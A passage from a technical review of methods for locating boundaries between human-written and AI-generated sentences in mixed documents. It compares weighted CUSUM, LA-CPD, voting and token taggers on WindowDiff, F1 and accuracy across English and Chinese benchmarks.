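For the main test, Li and colleagues took 100 human documents from each of three collections and had models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 write part of each one. Every document had one boundary, at a random position. The sentence scores came from AdaDetectGPT, a version of Fast-DetectGPT that learns from training data. The table gives WindowDiff, with the average number of boundaries reported for the stories in the last column:

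| Method | WikiQA | News | Story | Boundaries per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Unweighted CUSUM | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote over neighbouring sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| Sentence by sentence | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 13.5 |
| Asking the generating model | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 7.9 |
| TextTiling (splits text by topic) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.0 |

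Judging each sentence separately produced far too many boundaries, because every misjudged sentence in the middle of a passage adds two false ones. Weighted CUSUM did much better on news and stories. PaLD, which Li and colleagues ran only on WikiQA because it is slow, scored 0.49.

TextTiling found no boundary in any of the documents, so its scores are what a method gets for reporting no boundaries. Weighted CUSUM clearly beat those scores on news and WikiQA, but its 0.28 on stories is hardly better than TextTiling's 0.31. Simple voting equalled it on news and came closer to the right number of boundaries there, with an average of 1.3 compared with 2.7.

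WindowDiff can even improve when a detector reports almost no boundaries. Li and colleagues varied the threshold for accepting a change point on stories continued by GPT-5-mini. Raising it from 1 to 4 improved WindowDiff from 0.37 to 0.29, but at 4 the method reported only about one boundary per hundred documents.

Weighting by length made little difference in the main test. It helped more in a test whose units were paragraphs of one to eight sentences, and its advantage grew as paragraph lengths varied more.

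### Other scores and other kinds of mixing

An appendix repeats the test with simpler scores, including log-likelihood and LRR from Gemma 2 9B. These figures use a different version of WindowDiff, the average difference between the numbers of boundaries, which can exceed 1:

| Score | Method | WikiQA | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Sentence by sentence | 0.57 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
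| Log-likelihood | Majority vote | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Log-likelihood | Weighted CUSUM | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| LRR | Weighted CUSUM | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Weighted CUSUM | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Change-point detection removed most of the false boundaries that log-likelihood produces when it classifies sentences one at a time. On news, the average excess fell from 11.1 boundaries to 1.2. But predicting no boundaries would score about 0.3 on this version of WindowDiff, since a document with one true boundary and no predicted ones gets the same value on both versions. Log-likelihood with weighted CUSUM was therefore no better than predicting no boundaries on WikiQA or news, and worse on stories. It may still have found some of the true boundaries, because extra boundaries also worsen the WindowDiff score.

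Weighted CUSUM found the boundaries more accurately when the generated passage was longer, as the theory predicts. In a test on single tokens, its WindowDiff error was 0.38 when a model wrote 40 tokens and 0.22 when it wrote 100.

Weighted CUSUM's advantage over voting shrank when the author changed often. Li and colleagues divided stories into equal segments, written alternately by a human and Claude. With one boundary, weighted CUSUM scored 0.26 and voting 0.38 (lower is better). With eight boundaries, both scored 0.33.

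On CoAuthor, the method sorted segments into three clusters for human, joint and generated text. Both versions of CUSUM had a WindowDiff of 0.36, compared with 0.51 for voting and 0.39 for SegFormer, which Li and colleagues had trained on other CoAuthor essays. CUSUM did well for a method that needs no labelled essays to find boundaries, although the weighted version still reported 2.7 too few on average.

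### A test on Chinese text

*C-HAT-Bench* includes an independent test of the weighted method on Chinese texts in which models had replaced a block or several scattered passages. The method used a scoring model fine-tuned for the task. For comparison, the benchmark's team trained a tagger that labels every token as human or machine, based on the language model DeBERTa. The boundary F1 in the table counts a predicted boundary as correct if it lies within one sentence of a true one:

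| | Low, block | Low, scattered | High, block | High, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True boundaries per text | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Reported by weighted CUSUM | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Reported by the tagger | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Boundary F1, weighted CUSUM | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Boundary F1, tagger | 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Texts where the tagger found no boundary | 70.9% | 24.2% | 31.4% | 2.7% |

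Weighted CUSUM reported about four boundaries whether the text had one or five. It also reported too many on Li and colleagues' own stories. The tagger, by contrast, found no boundary in 70.9% of the texts that ended with a small generated block.

Weighted CUSUM can get a higher F1 on scattered text without finding those boundaries more easily, because four guesses are more likely to land near one of five true boundaries than near a single one. In a text of 30 sentences, a plausible number for about 1,200 Chinese characters, four boundaries placed at random would get an F1 of about 0.15 with one true boundary and 0.4 with five, which is close to the measured values.

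Weighted CUSUM also labelled sentences poorly on scattered text, with a kappa of 0.02 at low coverage and 0.05 at high coverage, almost no better than chance. The tagger's kappas were 0.26 and 0.24. Sentence scores are noisy and a scattered passage may be only a few sentences long, and the theory's guarantees are weakest under these conditions.

### LA-CPD and weak local evidence

In *LA-CPD*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), largely the same team behind C-HAT-Bench, try to avoid the false boundaries that arise when scores fluctuate within one author's writing. Their method rewards a cut only if the scores of several sentences before it differ from those of several sentences after it.

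The reward is the square of the weighted CUSUM statistic, computed on up to six sentences on either side of the cut. This window helps distinguish a real change from an isolated spike. For example, a human text that scores 0 except for 1.1 in the fifth sentence has the same jump after the fourth sentence as the earlier eight scores, from 0 to 1.1. With only one sentence on each side of the cut, both texts get a reward of 0.61. With four sentences on each side and equal weights, the real change gets 1.8 and the spike 0.15.

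LA-CPD combines these rewards with a penalty for the spread of scores inside each segment. It finds the best segmentation with zero, one, two and three cuts, then chooses among the four using a rule adapted from the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity. In a 40-sentence document, an extra cut has to reduce the remaining spread by at least 22%.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 stories and news articles, of which a fifth were fully human and the rest partly written by GPT-5.5. All the methods used the same sentence scores, from a small Gemma model fine-tuned on human and machine sentences. Overall, LA-CPD labelled 79.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 74.4% for the team's version of weighted CUSUM and 71.1% for voting. The averages hide large differences between kinds of text:

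| Method | Fully human | Continued from a new sentence | Continued mid-sentence | Generated middle | Two generated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 46.6% | 83.6% | 82.9% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| Weighted CUSUM | 87.2% | 72.4% | 76.1% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| LA-CPD | 90.7% | 79.1% | 81.7% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| LA-CPD, given the number of boundaries | 100% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 79.7% |

Voting was more accurate than LA-CPD on three of the four kinds of mixed text. It was less accurate overall mainly because it labelled more than half of the sentences in fully human documents as generated, which would rule it out for checking students' essays. Because LA-CPD's overall lead comes mainly from those documents, it is weak evidence of how well LA-CPD divides a text already known to be mixed.

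A generated passage in the middle of a human document was the hardest case. Even when Yang and colleagues gave LA-CPD the number of boundaries, its accuracy stayed at 71.4%. A method adapted from PaLD got 73.0% on these texts while finding almost none of the generated passages, so sentence accuracy is a weak test here. LA-CPD found more of the passages than the other methods, with an F1 of 0.34 for whole passages. A predicted passage counted as correct if its overlap with a true one was more than half of the text that the two covered together.

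Most of the benefit of the reward for sustained changes may come from the minimum segment length that accompanies it. The method requires segments of at least six sentences, but only when the reward is switched on. Removing the reward therefore also allowed single-sentence segments, and sentence accuracy fell from 79.6% to 71.5%. Reducing the reward to a third of its normal weight, which kept the minimum length, lowered accuracy only to 79.4%.

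That restriction suits the test documents, which had at most three boundaries, but not all real writing. At these settings, LA-CPD can't isolate an insertion of fewer than six sentences or find more than three boundaries, while many CoAuthor essays have about ten. It also labels any document in which it finds no boundary as human, so it would mislabel a fully generated essay with steady scores. The test included no such essays.

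Choosing the number of boundaries was also LA-CPD's main weakness on text from other sources. On encyclopedia passages continued by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it labelled only 55.2% of sentences correctly and had a passage F1 of 0.04. Given the true number of boundaries, it reached 89.4% and 0.92. The sentence scores evidently contained enough information to place the boundary in most of these documents, but without that number LA-CPD usually detected none.
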